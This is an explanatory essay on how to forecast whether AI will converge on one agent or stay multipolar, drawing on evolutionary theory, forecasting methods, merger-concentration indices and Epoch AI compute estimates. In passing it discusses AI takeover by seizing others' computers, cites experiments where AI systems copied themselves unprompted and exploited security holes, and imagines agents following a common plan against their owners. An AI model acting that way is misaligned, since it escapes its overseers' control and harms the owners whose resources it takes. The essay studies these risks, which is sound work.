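# Observable indicators of convergence toward one AI agent or stable multipolarity

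## What it would mean for AI to become one agent

A convergence forecast is the prediction that today's many AI systems and developers will give way to one agent. An "agent" here is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, such as a person, a government, or software that plans and carries out tasks for its user. Forecasters who expect convergence often argue by analogy with biology, where two kinds of microbe joined to form the complex cell, and single cells later joined to form animals and plants. Other forecasters expect several independent powers to persist, much as states have.

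The two outcomes call for different preparations. Hoffman's essay *Paths to singleton* points out that if a single AI ends up making the decisions, getting its values right may be the only problem worth solving. If many agents share power, it may matter more to build institutions that keep rewarding them for cooperating with each other and with people.

### Singletons and multipolarity

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency must be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. Having no challengers now doesn't show that an agency could stop one.

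The definition of a singleton is broad. It covers a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. Bostrom also counts a world in which all advanced cultures come to hold the same basic values, or in which one moral code spreads everywhere because its followers favour each other and punish defectors. A singleton could contain a wide variety of agents with conflicting aims, as a liberal state does. A superintelligent machine might only enforce a few background rules, so unobtrusively that people hardly noticed it. However, a world government on Earth would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within reach.

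Multipolarity means that several agents each control some of the resources and none stands above the rest. It is stable if none of them can overpower or absorb the others over some stated period. The period has to be stated because the claim that no one will take over in the next five years is much weaker than the claim that no one ever will. Hoffman describes humanity's present situation as multipolar but potentially unstable. He assumes that rivals can give way to a singleton but not the reverse, because a singleton would have the means and the motive to suppress new rivals. Bostrom is more careful and writes only that a singleton *might* be permanent, given good enough surveillance and security technology.

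Hoffman argues that strong agents don't already take everything from weak ones because conquest uses a lot of resources and destroys much of what the conqueror wanted. The most valuable thing a weaker party has is often its people and their willingness to work and trade. Advanced AI could change both of these reasons. An AI far stronger than its rivals might conquer them using few resources, and because software can copy itself, it might run the captured hardware as well as the old owner did. Hoffman doesn't settle whether anyone will ever be in that position, and leaves three possibilities open: a singleton may be infeasible or require too many resources, it may be so easy that one forms without anyone aiming at it, or it may be feasible only through an extraordinary effort.

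For now, the agents whose independence is in question are mostly companies and governments. A frontier developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, is a company or laboratory that trains models at or near the highest capability available. Training and running these models takes computing power, or compute, which analysts often measure in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determines how the model responds. Outsiders don't get the weights of a closed model and can use it only through a service that the developer or a partner runs. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run on their own machines.

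Whether a model is closed or open-weight affects who has power over whom. The developer of a closed model can alter it, raise its price or cut off a customer. Once other people hold copies of an open-weight model, its developer can't do any of this to those copies, and the holders can retrain them for purposes the developer never intended.

### The argument from evolution

In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry proposed that life became more complex largely through a few events in which the rules of inheritance changed. In many of these events, units that used to reproduce on their own became parts of a larger unit and could then reproduce only within it. Genes joined into chromosomes, microbes into complex cells, cells into bodies, and insects into colonies.

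Natural selection favours whatever leaves more copies, so a part that takes the group's benefits without contributing ought to outbreed its neighbours. The theory explains in steps why such parts don't destroy the group.

Independent units first begin to cooperate. West, Fisher and colleagues (2015) explain in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* that cooperation must produce a gain, and that the gain must reach the cooperators or their relatives. Under Hamilton's rule, helping a relative spreads when rB − C > 0, where C is the cost to the helper, B is the benefit to the one it helps, and r is how closely related the two are. Between full siblings r is typically one half, so a helper that gives up one offspring must bring its sibling more than two. Between cells that descend from one parent cell by simple division r is 1, so any help whose benefit exceeds its cost will spread.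 Consistent with this, obligate multicellular life, the kind that cannot go back to living as single cells, has arisen only where daughter cells stayed together after dividing. Slime moulds, whose cells gather from the surroundings, still form multicellular bodies for only part of their lives.

Then something has to suppress conflict. The chromosome is the clearest case. Loose genes inside an early cell compete to copy themselves fastest, and a gene that copies quickly but does nothing useful can starve the cell. Genes on one chromosome copy together or not at all. In models reviewed in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0* (Szathmáry, 2015), chromosomes spread even though a longer chromosome copies more slowly than a loose gene, because they suppress competition inside the cell and make a daughter cell less likely to lack a gene it needs. In *Conflict and conflict resolution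 in the major transitions*, Bourke (2023) argues that each transition needed internal conflict to be in check before it could proceed stably, and that conflict remained a danger afterwards.

Next, the parts lose the ability to reproduce alone. West and colleagues call this mutual dependence, and it usually follows a division of labour so specialised that no part can manage by itself. Finally, once the parts reproduce only together, differences in reproductive success are between wholes, so selection begins to act on the whole instead of the parts.

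Low conflict and mutual dependence are separate conditions, and some animals meet only one. West and colleagues judge that social aphids have little conflict within the group, but a mother can still breed without her soldiers. *Melipona* bees depend on one another completely but are still in conflict over reproduction. Neither counts as a completed transition. West and colleagues judge that human societies meet neither condition.

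The theory also distinguishes two ways of joining. In a fraternal transition, similar units stay together, as cells did in the first animals. In an egalitarian transition, unlike partners combine, as two microbes did to form the complex cell. The distinction applies roughly to AI, since a thousand copies of one model resemble a clone, while systems from rival companies would have to join as unlike partners. The resemblance to a clone is weak, though. Hamilton's rule works because relatives pass on the same genes, and a copy of a model gains no descendants by helping another copy.

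In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, the biologist Paul Rainey (2026) works out what the theory would require of AI. His test is whether variation, inheritance and differences in reproductive success exist at the level of the combined human-AI unit, and he describes three possible routes. In the first, AI systems persist as infrastructure that shapes which people thrive. He thinks large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, broadly fit here, since developers retrain and update them but they do not have offspring. This route changes the conditions under which people evolve but creates no new individual, because the combination does not reproduce. In the second, AI systems reproduce and evolve as lineages of their own, and then they and humans become dependent on each other. In the third, parents pass AI systems on to their children, so that a person and an inherited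 AI form one lineage.

All three concern humans joined with AI, not AIs merging with each other. Rainey's example about firms comes closest to the industry's own structure. Companies compete, but they don't ordinarily have offspring. If a company's routines and knowledge were held in a portable AI system, someone could copy it into a new setting, recruit new staff around it, and get a descendant firm that resembled its parent. Markets would then select among business–AI combinations. Humans might not end up in control of such a union. The bacterium that became the mitochondrion, the part of the cell that supplies energy, lost its independence and most of its genes, and Rainey sees nothing in evolutionary theory that guarantees control to whoever started the partnership.

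In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. In a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary, Szathmáry warned of a new major transition in which evolvable AI would replace humans or at least dominate them. He did not say that this AI would be one agent.

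Bostrom thinks a singleton, a world with one agency at the top, is more likely than not in the long run. He argues partly from human history, in which people have lived in bands, then chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and now also under regional alliances and international bodies. If that trend continues, it ends in a singleton. He also argues that a breakthrough in AI could give one party a decisive lead, among other reasons. But he notes that some technologies, such as cryptography, could push the other way.

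It is doubtful that Bostrom's trend is a major transition in the biologists' sense. Szathmáry keeps human societies with language on his revised list of major transitions, but *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* summarises critics who object that people never became parts of a higher-level individual. So someone could accept the biological theory and reject Bostrom's extrapolation, or the reverse, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

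### Two limits of the analogy

Past evolutionary transitions left a great many organisms, with no single one in charge. *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions* states that the new, more complex level coexists with the simpler ones rather than replacing them. Szathmáry grants that one can still regard Earth as dominated by prokaryotes, the simple cells that include bacteria. Animals still eat each other, even though each animal is made of cooperating cells.

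Selection can only act on a population, so each transition produces a new population of larger individuals that vary and compete. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019) includes this in its account of what a transition is. A singleton would be a population of one, with no competitors. Taken at face value, the biological precedent therefore supports a forecast of fewer and larger competitors, but the last step, from a few to one, needs a different argument. The precedent doesn't make even the earlier steps inevitable. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry thought that the transitions could easily not have happened and that there may be no more of them, and West and colleagues stress that many cooperative groups are not on their way to a further transition.

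The other limit is that AI development may not be the relevant kind of evolution. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that it meets the minimal conditions for natural selection: systems differ, some succeed more than others, and successors inherit features. But they argue that it is only weakly Darwinian. Engineers choose which systems to build and release, with some idea of what each change will do. Good ideas pass freely between companies, so a system can inherit features from several lineages. A new system may also be a large redesign, whereas an organism differs only slightly from its parents. Boudry and Friederich think domestication is a better comparison, because breeders controlled which dogs had puppies and got meek or fierce dogs depending on which they wanted.

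Boudry and Friederich allow that ordinary natural selection could return if AI systems "went feral", meaning that they began to copy themselves and compete for resources without human supervision. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think this may be close. Their 2026 *Reply to Boudry* cites experiments in which AI systems replicated themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which systems exploited security holes to make unauthorised copies. They add that selective breeding by humans can go wrong too, since evaluators see only how a complex system behaves and can miss a rare catastrophic failure. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that dog breeders knew nothing of genetics either. Yet he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so the two sides disagree less about policy than about how likely the danger is. Boudry and Friederich's case looks right for the models that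 companies train and release, but it depends on people keeping control of the copying.

This weakens the convergence forecast less than it may seem to, because Boudry and Friederich were answering the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks's claim that natural selection will make AI systems selfish and hungry for dominance, not arguing about how many agents will remain. If they are right, natural selection is unlikely to merge AI systems into one, but other routes to convergence don't require anything to reproduce. A company can still buy its rivals, a government can still take over a laboratory, and a sufficiently powerful AI could still seize other people's computers. However, the free movement of ideas that makes AI development un-Darwinian also helps laggards. Hoffman argues that when techniques leak or are sold, any well-funded competitor can follow the leader, which favours a multipolar outcome.

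### Four things that "one AI" can mean

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from the phrase "one agent", which can refer to how many AI systems there are or to whether an individual system is coherent enough to count as an agent. Boudry describes a recent case in which Séb Krier of Google criticised a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for assuming that advanced AI must come as a "unitary" entity with drives of its own. The group replied that its scenario contained many AIs with many different goals. On Boudry's reading, Krier was objecting to the assumption that each individual system would have goals coherent enough to make it a single agent.

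At least four claims travel under the name "one AI", and each can be true while the other three are false.

One company could dominate the market for AI without achieving supremacy. A developer that made nearly all sales of AI services might still offer dozens of unrelated models, whose copies work for customers who are suing one another. It would also still have to obey courts and tax offices. Standard Oil refined most of America's oil around 1900, but the Supreme Court ordered its breakup in 1911.

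One model, or one family of closely related models, could be in use everywhere. If the best model had open weights, thousands of firms and several hostile governments could each run it on their own hardware. No company would dominate, since nobody would have to pay the developer, and no authority could recall the copies. The copies need not act together either. For example, two of them could negotiate the price of a house, one for the buyer and one for the seller. Hoffman assumes that agents with the *same goals* will coordinate so well that they may as well count as one. This may be true, but copies with the same weights can have different goals, because a model's instructions and later training also affect what it pursues. How far copies of a model share aims apart from those in their instructions is an important open question.

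Many AI agents could act as a unit. For example, a shipping firm might run on several hundred agents, built on models from three competing developers, that divide the work, share information and follow one plan. The group would behave like a single agent, and a test of collective agency might well classify it as one, but it would control nothing outside the firm, and the three developers would remain rivals. Conversely, a customer using a single product may not be dealing with any lasting agent. Boudry quotes the researcher Eric Drexler on systems in which dozens of models start up on demand, do a brief task and shut down, with "no persistent, unified entity" behind them.

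One authority could be able to command the rest. For example, the major powers might set up an agency that controls every large data centre, can shut any of them down, and can defeat any state or company that tries to build one in secret. Twenty developers might still compete under it with twenty different families of models, and their agents might constantly disagree, so the AI industry could look more plural than in the other three examples. Yet this is the only one of the four that clearly describes a singleton, provided that the agency can also deal with every other kind of threat.

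## How to choose signals that can tell the outcomes apart

A forecast of convergence toward one agent cannot be proven wrong unless it includes a date. Someone who expects a singleton can look at ten independent developers, or a hundred, and say that it is still early. A forecast that several powers will persist can be proven wrong only when somebody takes over, and by then the information is of little use.

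The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008), a training manual for US intelligence analysts, warns against questions that are too broad or ambiguous, such as "What is the status of Russia's air defense system?" "Will AI converge?" has the same problem. To make it answerable, a forecaster has to specify a date, what counts as one agent, and how the change would happen.

The meaning of "one" is unclear even to people who have thought about it carefully. In a comment on Hoffman's essay, Owen Cotton-Barratt wrote that he would also count a "cooperative singleton", in which agents with different goals cooperate so well that the world acts as a unit. Hoffman replied that the line between this and a cooperative multipolar world is blurry, and called that a major weakness of his scheme. If the United States and China signed a treaty in 2031 under which a joint inspectorate licensed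 every large training run, one forecaster could call it convergence and another could call it coexistence, and each would think their forecast had been right. They could avoid this by agreeing now on a test, such as whether the inspectorate could stop a signatory that broke the treaty.

The signals to expect beforehand depend on how one agent comes to dominate. In one of Hoffman's scenarios, the leading developer stops selling its advances and uses them to improve its own systems, so its lead grows. This would probably leave traces for years. In another, an AI suddenly gains a huge amount of hardware by breaking into other people's computers. Hoffman thinks this could overcome conditions that otherwise strongly favour multipolarity, in which case the market might look competitive until the week it happened. A forecaster who has the sudden path in mind should say so, because market data then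 won't be evidence for or against the forecast.

Here is a model of two rival hypotheses with all three parts:

> Under convergence, by December 31, 2032, a single authority (a company, a government, a joint body or an AI) will decide who may train frontier models anywhere in the world, and no one else will be able to train one against its will. This will happen because one developer's lead grows each year until its rivals sell their businesses, close down or need its permission to continue.

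Under stable multipolarity, from January 1, 2027 to December 31, 2032, at least three developers under separate control, in at least two countries that do not take orders from each other, will each have a model no more than twelve months behind the best. None will be able to stop or absorb the others, because techniques and computing power will keep reaching more than one of them.

Someone else might choose two developers instead of three, or eighteen months instead of twelve, but those choices matter less than making sure the two hypotheses cannot both be true. Both could still be false if, for example, one developer in 2032 were two years ahead of everyone else but had no power to stop anyone. A complete list therefore needs a third entry, "neither", and a forecaster who thinks it is the most likely outcome should say so.

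### Evidence that fits both hypotheses

Richards Heuer's *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* (1999) describes a method he developed for intelligence analysts who have to choose between explanations. He compares weak evidence to a fever, which is good evidence that a patient is ill but little help in identifying the illness, because so many illnesses cause fever. Analysts using his method draw up a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. For each cell, they can ask how probable the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true.

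Dividing one of these probabilities by the other gives the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(observation, if convergence is true) ÷ P(observation, if stable multipolarity is true)

A likelihood ratio above 1 is evidence for convergence, one below 1 is evidence for stable multipolarity, and one near 1 is little evidence for either. The updated odds of convergence are the odds held before the observation multiplied by this ratio.

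A forecaster might give a rise in total AI spending next year a probability of 95% if the world is heading toward convergence and 90% if several powers are going to persist. The ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06. Starting from even odds, seeing the rise would increase the probability of convergence from 50% to only 51.4%. The rise would therefore barely help distinguish the two outcomes, even if it were dramatic and mattered a great deal for other questions.

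Suppose a forecaster starts with a 50% probability of convergence. The forecaster also estimates that the leading developer's lead over the second-placed one has a 40% chance of doubling within a year under convergence, and a 10% chance under stable multipolarity. If the lead doubles, the ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.10, or 4, and the probability of convergence rises to 80%. If it does not, the ratio is 0.60 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.67, and the forecaster must lower the estimate to 40%. These probabilities are illustrative. Combining several signals takes more care, because two of them may reflect the same event.

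*Indicators* (2012), by the training company Pherson Associates, describes a rougher version of this method without numbers. Analysts rate how likely each indicator is to appear in each of several mutually exclusive scenarios, from "highly likely" to "highly unlikely", and discard those that point to several scenarios. In one example, the signs that one gang has come to dominate an area include merchants who report paying protection money to the same gang and a decline in violence between gangs. The decline in violence could also follow a truce between surviving gangs, but the payments are much harder to explain unless one gang has won. Likewise, a year without price wars or lawsuits between AI developers would fit both a stable balance and a victory by one developer.

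Missing evidence needs the same treatment. Shortly before India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, US intelligence agencies reported no indication that it would do so soon. Heuer advises anyone about to write "there is no evidence that" to ask whether evidence would be visible if the hypothesis were true. If India was hiding its preparations well, an analyst would have seen nothing whether or not a test was coming, so the likelihood ratio of seeing nothing was close to 1. Similarly, if a company kept its best model secret, the public rankings would not change, so a narrow gap in those rankings would be weak evidence against a hidden lead.

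It is uncertain how much these techniques improve forecasts. The research organisation RAND found that the intelligence agencies were strongly promoting structured techniques but had made little effort to assess whether these improved analysis. Heuer himself warns that the result still depends on fallible judgment. Here, people use that judgment to estimate the probabilities. Two honest people may well disagree about them, but they can see which estimates they disagree about.

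### Trends, early warnings and thresholds

A level is a measurement's current value, and a trend is how it is changing. For example, the leader in one market might have 60% of sales, down from 80% three years ago, while the leader in another has 30%, up from 10%. The first market is more concentrated, but the second looks more like it is converging. Levels become informative mainly when one party has almost everything.

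A forecast with a date also implies how fast the trend must move. Suppose a forecaster expects a developer to grow from 30% of a market at the start of 2027 to 90% by the end of 2032. The developer must gain an average of ten percentage points a year. If it has gained only six points in total after three years, it will need eighteen a year from then on. Growth can accelerate, so the forecast could still be right, but a forecaster who was counting on acceleration should have said so at the start. Slow changes are also easy to overlook. The Defense Intelligence Agency warns that analysts who cover one subject for a long time can miss the significance of incremental change, and it recommends indicators as a safeguard.

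Some signals move before the outcome and others after it. Companies order chips and build data centres before the models that will run on them exist, while revenue usually comes later. A rival may have been unable to compete for years by the time it goes bankrupt or accepts a takeover. Early signals give more time to respond but also more false alarms, since companies cancel orders and leave buildings half empty. Both kinds are worth tracking, because the later signals can be used to check the earlier ones.

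How much warning a signal must give depends on what someone would do with it. James Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) starts from an existing plan and looks for assumptions that are both "load-bearing", meaning that the plan's success depends heavily on them, and vulnerable to future events. For each one, the planner chooses signposts, which are events or thresholds showing that the assumption has failed or become dangerously weak. Dewar's example is a dinner on a restaurant patio. A morning forecast of evening rain is a useful signpost because there is still time to move the dinner indoors. For a government that uses one company's AI, a load-bearing assumption might be that it could switch to a rival if the company cut it off. If switching takes eighteen months, a signpost that appears six months before the last good rival disappears is too late.

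People should write down thresholds before the data arrive. Otherwise, if a leader's share rises from 30% to 36%, someone who believes in convergence will see it as the start of convergence, while a sceptic will see an ordinary fluctuation. Heuer's final step is to specify in advance which observations would suggest a significant change in the probabilities, because this makes them harder to explain away later. Pherson Associates illustrates the idea with a chart of foreign currency reserves in the early 1990s, plotted against a fixed warning line.

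A threshold for AI might read: "Convergence has become more likely if, according to a named index, the second-placed developer was more than nine months behind the leader in every quarter of 2028, and less likely if it was under three months behind in every quarter." Results in between would leave the forecast roughly unchanged. This threshold specifies the measure, the publisher and the period, and the result could count for or against convergence.

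Thresholds also go out of date. Pherson Associates warns that an old list of indicators can reinforce analysts' biases and make their readers complacent, and that the people being watched may learn the indicators and adapt. For example, a developer that wanted to look less dominant could sell through legally separate partners that it controls. Adding a dated new version of a threshold is better than overwriting the old one, because readers can then check whether the change came before or after an inconvenient result.

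### Counting competitors

Several of the signals are about concentration, meaning how unequally a few parties divide something between them. The simplest measure is the combined share of the top few firms. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI, uses every firm's share. It is the sum of the squares of the percentage shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) is 10,000 when one firm has everything and close to zero when there are very many small firms. It gives large firms extra weight because it sums the squares of the firms' percentage shares. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the effective number of firms, which is the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same HHI.

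Suppose five firms have 40%, 25%, 15%, 10% and 10% of a market, so the top three have 80%. The HHI is 1,600 + 625 + 225 + 100 + 100 = 2,650, and the effective number of firms is 10,000 ÷ 2,650, or about 3.8. In a second market, one firm has 60% and four have 10% each. The top three again have 80%, but the HHI is 4,000 and the effective number is 2.5. The top-three share alone doesn't distinguish the two markets, even though only the first has a strong second firm.

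US competition authorities use the HHI to judge mergers. According to the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, they presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and either leaves the market highly concentrated, with an HHI above 1,800, or gives the merged firm more than 30% of the market. The companies can rebut this presumption. A merger raises the HHI by twice the product of the two firms' shares. If the firms with 15% and 10% in the five-firm market merged, the HHI would rise by 2 × 15 × 10 = 300, to 2,950, and the presumption would apply.

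These thresholds have changed over time. Under the 2010 guidelines, a merger was presumed illegal only if it left the HHI above 2,500 and raised it by more than 200 (Congressional Research Service, 2024), and the Department of Justice called markets between 1,500 and 2,500 "moderately concentrated". The 2023 guidelines returned to the 1982 thresholds of 1,800 and 100. Covington's *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2025) reports that the Trump administration decided to keep the 2023 guidelines. A market with an unchanged HHI of 2,000 therefore went from moderately to highly concentrated, so recording the HHI is safer than recording the label.

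The official threshold for high concentration is also far from a market with only one firm. Five equal firms give an HHI of 2,000, which counts as highly concentrated, but five equal and independent AI developers would clearly be multipolar. The guidelines are meant to protect customers from mergers that weaken competition, which can happen long before anyone could take over. If one firm had 90% of a market and another had 10%, the HHI would be 8,200 and the effective number of firms about 1.2.

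The HHI also doesn't track which firm holds which share, so it can stay at 2,650 even if a different firm holds the 40% share each year and none is gaining a lasting lead. And it treats firms as independent even when they are not. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) argue that ties between organisations create power, because whoever controls a scarce input can set the terms for those who need it. They collected over 13,000 public documents describing supply deals, investments, acquisitions and other links among about 9,700 organisations, and they caution that these documents omit private deals. Suppose the largest firm in the five-firm market supplies all of the second-largest firm's computing power and could cut it off. Counting the two as one raises the HHI from 2,650 to 4,650 and lowers the effective number of firms from 3.8 to 2.2.

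### What each outcome predicts

The predictions in the table assume a gradual path, as in the two model hypotheses. We can't firmly predict how similar models would be under stable multipolarity, so the row on model similarity helps show whether one model is spreading everywhere but gives little evidence about who holds power.

| Signal | Convergence predicts | Stable multipolarity predicts | Meaning of "one AI" it tests |
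|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of computing power | One party's share grows each year towards a large majority | Several parties keep large shares that no rival can switch off | One authority commands the rest |
| Shares of revenue and usage | The HHI rises and the same firm stays in front | The HHI is steady or falls, or the leader changes | One company dominates the market |
| Ownership, investment and supply ties | Rivals come to depend on one party that could cut them off | Developers have other suppliers and investors to turn to | One company dominates; one authority commands |
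| Time by which rivals trail the leader | It lengthens from year to year | It stays short, or the leaders trade places | One company dominates; one authority commands |
| Time by which open-weight models trail the best closed ones | It lengthens, or developers stop releasing weights | It stays short enough for outsiders to keep up | One company dominates; one authority commands |
| Speed-up of research by AI | The leader's research accelerates and rivals cannot match it | Rivals achieve a similar speed-up soon afterwards | One authority commands the rest |
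| Similarity and shared ancestry of models | Most models in use come from one family | No firm prediction | One model is in use everywhere |
| Coordination among agents | Agents with different owners follow a common plan, even against their owners' instructions | Agents may form teams, but the teams serve rival owners | Many agents act as a unit |
| Attempts to stop a rival's training | One authority succeeds across borders and the rival cannot resume | Attempts fail, or the rival continues elsewhere | One authority commands the rest |

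## Measuring who controls computing power

If AI is converging gradually on one agent, one party's share of the world's computing power should grow year after year, until nobody else has enough to train a competing model. Computing power is easier to measure than most signals, because it comes from physical chips that few companies make and that use a lot of electricity. But no public register lists who has the chips, so outsiders have to estimate. The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation.

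### From chips to shares

Measuring who controls computing power starts with counting chips. Epoch AI estimates chip sales mainly from the revenue reported by makers such as Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, and uses company disclosures, analysts' research and press reports to work out who bought the chips. The count leaves out unsold stock and chips smuggled into China. It includes some chips that nobody can use yet, because a maker may book a sale when it delivers to a server assembler, weeks or months before the chips are running in a data centre.

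Chips differ in speed, so Epoch AI converts them to H100-equivalents (H100e). It divides the maximum number of 8-bit operations a chip can do per second by the figure for the Nvidia H100, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. Because the conversion uses theoretical maximum speeds, two fleets with the same H100e may do different amounts of useful work, depending on the task.

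A measure of who controls computing power can assign chips to their owner or to their user. When a developer rents chips from a cloud company, Epoch AI counts them under the cloud company in its ownership figures and under the developer in its usage figures. The choice matters a lot because OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use.

A developer's share of computing power depends on the total it is measured against. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e) worldwide by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were running if chips take three months to install, and about 12 million if they take six. OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e was 9% of the total sold, 11% of the total running if installation takes three months, and 15% if it takes six.

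Each estimate needs an error range. Epoch AI draws random values for every uncertain input, repeats the calculation many times, and reports the median and the range that contains the middle 90% of the results. The ranking of two companies can be clear even when their ranges overlap. For example, if Nvidia sold more chips than analysts think, all its large customers have more chips than estimated, but the largest customer still has the most.

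### How Epoch AI estimates use

Developers rarely disclose which chips they have, so Epoch AI uses whatever each has revealed. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes the calculations.

OpenAI disclosed the power capacity of the data centres it uses: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To convert power into computing capacity, Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year had the same mix as Nvidia's sales. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and networking equipment, so one megawatt runs about 690 of them. A newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100 equivalents (H100e), so one megawatt provides about 1,210 H100e. For OpenAI's probable mix of chips, this method gives 1.74 million H100e. As a check, Epoch AI also divided the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing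 in 2025 by typical rental prices, which gave 1.64 million.

The evidence on Anthropic is weaker because it comes from a competitor, which may be biased. OpenAI told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI multiplies this figure by a lower average of about 865 H100e per megawatt, because roughly half of Anthropic's capacity probably consisted of Amazon's less efficient Trainium2 chips, and gets 1.19 million H100e. Spending suggests a wider gap between the two companies. Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing as OpenAI in 2025, although according to the memo it had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power capacity. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less per chip.

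For Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, the difficulty is dividing up a much larger fleet. Google owned about 4.98 million H100e, of which Epoch AI assumes 69% was running. Google said that about half of its computing power for machine learning went to its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models and research used 35% of that half and 57% of the other, or 46% overall:

4.98 million × 0.69 × 0.46 ≈ 1.58 million H100e

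Meta's laboratory is a similar case, because Meta also uses AI chips to choose what people see on Instagram and Facebook. Epoch AI assumes that the laboratory got about half of Meta's AI chips and calls this guess "vibe-sy". The computing power of SpaceXAI, formerly xAI and now part of SpaceX, is easier to estimate, because nearly all its chips were in two data centres near Memphis, and SpaceX has described their size.

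"Use" covers both research and serving customers. OpenAI split its computing power roughly evenly between the two in 2025, so a developer with fewer chips and fewer customers could have had as much left for research as OpenAI did. OpenAI's figure probably leaves out the chips Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers, which might add as much as a quarter to the figure.

### Five developers in December 2025

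Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for the end of 2025. The shares are of the five developers' combined total.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) | Share of the five | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 28.4% | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 25.8% | Google |
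| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 19.4% | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 16.3% | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 10.0% | SpaceX |

Epoch AI's documentation has a slightly higher figure for SpaceXAI, 635,000 H100e, which makes almost no difference to the shares.

These shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) of:

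28.4² + 25.8² + 19.4² + 16.3² + 10.0² ≈ 2,200

That is equivalent to about 4.5 firms of equal size. Five firms have the lowest possible HHI, 2,000, when they are all the same size, so these five were close to equal.

The error ranges make it uncertain which firm had the most computing power, and DeepMind may well have had more than OpenAI. They make less difference to the estimate of concentration. Even if DeepMind was at the top of its range and the other four firms were at the bottom of theirs, DeepMind would have had 44% of the total and the HHI would have been about 2,800, which is equivalent to 3.6 equal firms.

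The trend in concentration is more informative than the level, and concentration among the five companies hardly changed during 2025. Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2024 were 420,000 H100e for DeepMind, about 385,000 for OpenAI, 248,000 for Meta, 209,000 for Anthropic and 203,000 for SpaceXAI, which also give an HHI of about 2,200. During 2025 the combined total grew about fourfold, Anthropic overtook Meta, and OpenAI probably overtook DeepMind. The 2024 estimates are rough (DeepMind's range runs from 214,000 to 775,000), so the error could hide a modest change in concentration.

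Comparing only five developers probably leaves out more than half of the world's computing power. Their combined 6.1 million H100e was 31% of all the chips sold, or 38% of those running if installation takes three months. If installation takes six months, their share was about 47%, or 51% without reducing the estimates for Google and Meta to account for the longer delay. The remaining chips ran smaller developers' models, open-weight models, advertising and recommendation systems, robotics and biology, among other things.

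The HHI falls from 2,200 to about 330 if each developer's share is calculated from the 16 million H100e running worldwide and the remaining users are all tiny. The true figure is higher because some of those users are large. Epoch AI has not yet estimated how much computing power the laboratories inside Microsoft and Amazon use, or how much Chinese developers use under US export controls that restrict their access to chips. A forecaster who tracks this HHI should decide in advance which developers to include and which total to divide by.

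Ownership is much more concentrated than use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter. The rise fits convergence better than a fall would have, but since it is in the five companies' combined share, it doesn't show that any of them is pulling away from the other four.

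### How fast a share could grow

A share grows whenever its holder adds chips faster than the world does. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's roughly tripled. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's running chips at the end of that year, and works out what would happen if a 20% share kept growing a third faster than the total:

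share after t years = 20% × (4/3)ᵗ

The share doubles in about 2.4 years and reaches 84% after five, which Epoch AI rounds to 2.5 years and about 80%. Even then, the share would be split between two companies. If each had 40%, the HHI would be at least 3,200, and neither could simply overrule the other.

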